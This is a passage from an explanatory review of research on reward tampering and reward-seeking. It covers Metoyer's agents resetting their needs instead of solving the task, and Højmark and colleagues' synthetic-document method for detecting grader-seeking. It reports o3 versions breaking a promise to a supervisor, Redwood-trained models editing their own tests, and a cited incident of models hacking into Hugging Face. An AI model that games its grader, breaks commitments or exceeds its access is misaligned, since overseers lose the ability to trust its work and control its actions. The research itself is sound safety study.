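The needs helped only when the agent could not reset them. With normalization on, agents that received only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding needs that grew by 1/160 per step raised this to 20 runs, but also adding the tampering action, which let the agent reset its needs, cut it to 1.

### What a small price changes

Charging the agent for each press restored the task. Metoyer varied the price with needs growing by 1/160 a step and normalization on:

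| Price per press | Runs solved, of 20 | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

For a smaller grid that did not require new views, Metoyer calculated that an ideal agent stops pressing when the penalty exceeds about 0.011. At a penalty of 0.01, an ideal agent would press once and then go on to the goal, but the trained agents kept pressing and mostly failed. At 0.1, every run succeeded, although seven of the 20 agents still pressed at least once per episode and learning was slower than when agents could not press.

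Before the experiment, Metoyer had predicted in writing that about 17 of 20 agents would keep tampering at that setting and only three would solve the game, but the opposite happened. In all, 9 of Metoyer's 23 hypotheses failed.

Several of the failures concerned what Metoyer calls farming, in which an agent without the tampering action keeps dropping the key and picking it up again because each pick-up relieves a need. In DoorKey with normalization on, no agents farmed when needs grew by 1/160 a step, but 18 of 20 did at 1/30. Farming was also a poor strategy. At a growth rate of 1/20, the other two needs stayed near their maximum, and the farming agents' reward from their needs was worse than −1.2 per episode. Metoyer predicted that agents would farm in KeyCorridor as well, but they stopped early and all solved the game. A theory that farming starts before an agent first finds the goal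 also failed. When agents started close to the goal early in training, 10 of 20 ended up farming, compared with 9 otherwise.

Another of Metoyer's predictions failed, and this helps to explain the tampering results. Metoyer expected that at least a fifth of the agents that found the goal but ended up failing would first have partly learned to reach it. Only 7 of 77 (9%) had. Nearly all 77 found the goal by chance early in training, but most never learned from it.

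Metoyer suggests a reason that nobody has tested. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and probably already earns it most of the 0.75. The frequent small rewards for pressing may mask the rare reward for reaching the goal.

The experiments cover two simple games and one learning method. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random behaviour, which could matter a great deal because the failed agents act almost at random. Still, the results show that arguments from incentives can fail for trained agents. An ideal agent has no reason to abandon the task when the reward from tampering is capped below the reward from the task, but these agents abandoned it anyway.

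### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

None of this shows that an agent wants reward. Metoyer's agents are small networks with no concept of a reward signal, and their behaviour fits Turner's view that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming its goal. Language models, however, may have such a concept, because their training data includes descriptions of how developers train them.

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which means scoring well in unintended ways, from reward-seeking, which means working out what would earn a high reward and acting on it. People often confuse the two. A game-playing agent that steered a boat in circles to collect points was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of reward. A model that could cheat on a programming test but doesn't because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

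In training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers want behave identically. To tell them apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what models believed about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues did this by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy might read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other would read the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no described behavior to imitate. The researchers avoided putting these claims in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or realize it was being tested.

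The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's. In early trials where they gave only the grader's preference, models assumed that other authorities shared it. A model that adopts a coding style after reading that the grader likes it may simply think that users like it too.

The measure compares how often the two copies do the same thing. Let $R_1$ be the rate when the grader supposedly favours the behaviour and the other authority opposes it, and $R_2$ the rate when their preferences are swapped. The gap in log-odds is

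$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

### What happened to o3

The main test used versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at four points in one reinforcement learning run, without any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the job. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

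| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the formula above, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did when it believed the grader rewards finishing, so that belief did not make it less honest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its word, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted otherwise. The late version was also much more sensitive than the early one to beliefs about the grader in a second task, where it could falsify a report.

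Højmark and colleagues also measured harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The versions' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

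The method also identified models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests that checked their work. This is tampering in the ordinary sense, and the models discovered it themselves. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

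As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each copy had been trained to please. But on three of the four tests, the copy trained to please users still slightly favored the grader, probably because the original model already did.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows over training comes from a single run of one model. In December 2026, vigji tried to reproduce this growth in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but found none (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo's training may not have produced any reward-seeking, or the test may have missed it. Højmark and colleagues warn that a poor setup can hide reward-seeking in a new model, and they had to revise their own documents and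 training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represents tasks differently depending on how hackable they are, and that it has more unspoken thoughts about graders as training goes on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping it earn reward.

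### Why training might favour it

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework measures the separate training pressures behind a change and is meant to replace verbal arguments about what training favours with checkable quantities. The researchers tested it on several models and training methods.

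A similar analysis, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, it gives the change in how common a trait is after one round of selection:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a response with the trait and 0 for one without it, $w$ is how strongly training reinforces the response, and a bar means an average. Suppose 10% of a model's responses involve reasoning about the grader. These succeed 60% of the time, the rest succeed 50% of the time, and training reinforces responses in proportion to their success. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, and the average success rate is 0.51, so the trait's share rises by about 1.8 percentage points in one round. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches about 81% after 20 rounds.

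According to the equation, a trait can spread without causing the success. If careful programmers also tended to mention graders, mentioning graders would spread along with careful programming. *Trait Hitchhiking* is about traits that spread this way even though the reward does not target them.

This supports Turner's point that training selects for whatever accompanies reward, not specifically for a desire for reward. But by the same reasoning, reward-seeking will spread if it brings more reward than the alternatives and occurs often enough at the start for training to reinforce it.

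The Apollo Research paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, a post, reaches a similar conclusion for a simple mathematical model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant however rare it is at first.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a local trick starts out a million times as likely as working out what the grader rewards, and each reinforcement multiplies a strategy's odds by 1.02. If both strategies get 1,000 reinforcements in a single environment, their odds grow equally and the trick stays a million times as likely. If the 1,000 are spread over 100 environments that each need a different trick, each trick gets only 10, while working out what the grader rewards gets all 1,000 and ends up about 330 times as likely as any one trick. This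 assumes that working out what the grader rewards succeeds in every environment and that learning it in one carries over to the rest.

### How far this settles the dispute

The o3 results are the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model act on what it thinks earns reward, even against its developers' wishes. They count against the view that ordinary training is unlikely to produce reward-seeking. They do not show that o3 values reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues' definition of a reward-seeker also includes a model that pleases its grader only to avoid being changed. They also do not test Cohen's claim that an advanced agent would seize control of its reward and defend it against people.

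Meinke goes further and considers today's models "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, citing an incident in which models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Training had surely never rewarded that action, so Meinke concludes that the models derived it from a general pursuit of reward. This is an interpretation of one incident, and the Olmo result is a reason to doubt that every training run has the same effect.

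If variety does favour reward-seeking, then making training more varied, a standard remedy for wrong goals, could make reward-seeking worse. Developers could stop a CoinRun agent from learning to run to the end of the level by moving the coin around during training, because running to the end would no longer earn reward. But a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards still gets full reward, however many new tasks its developers add.
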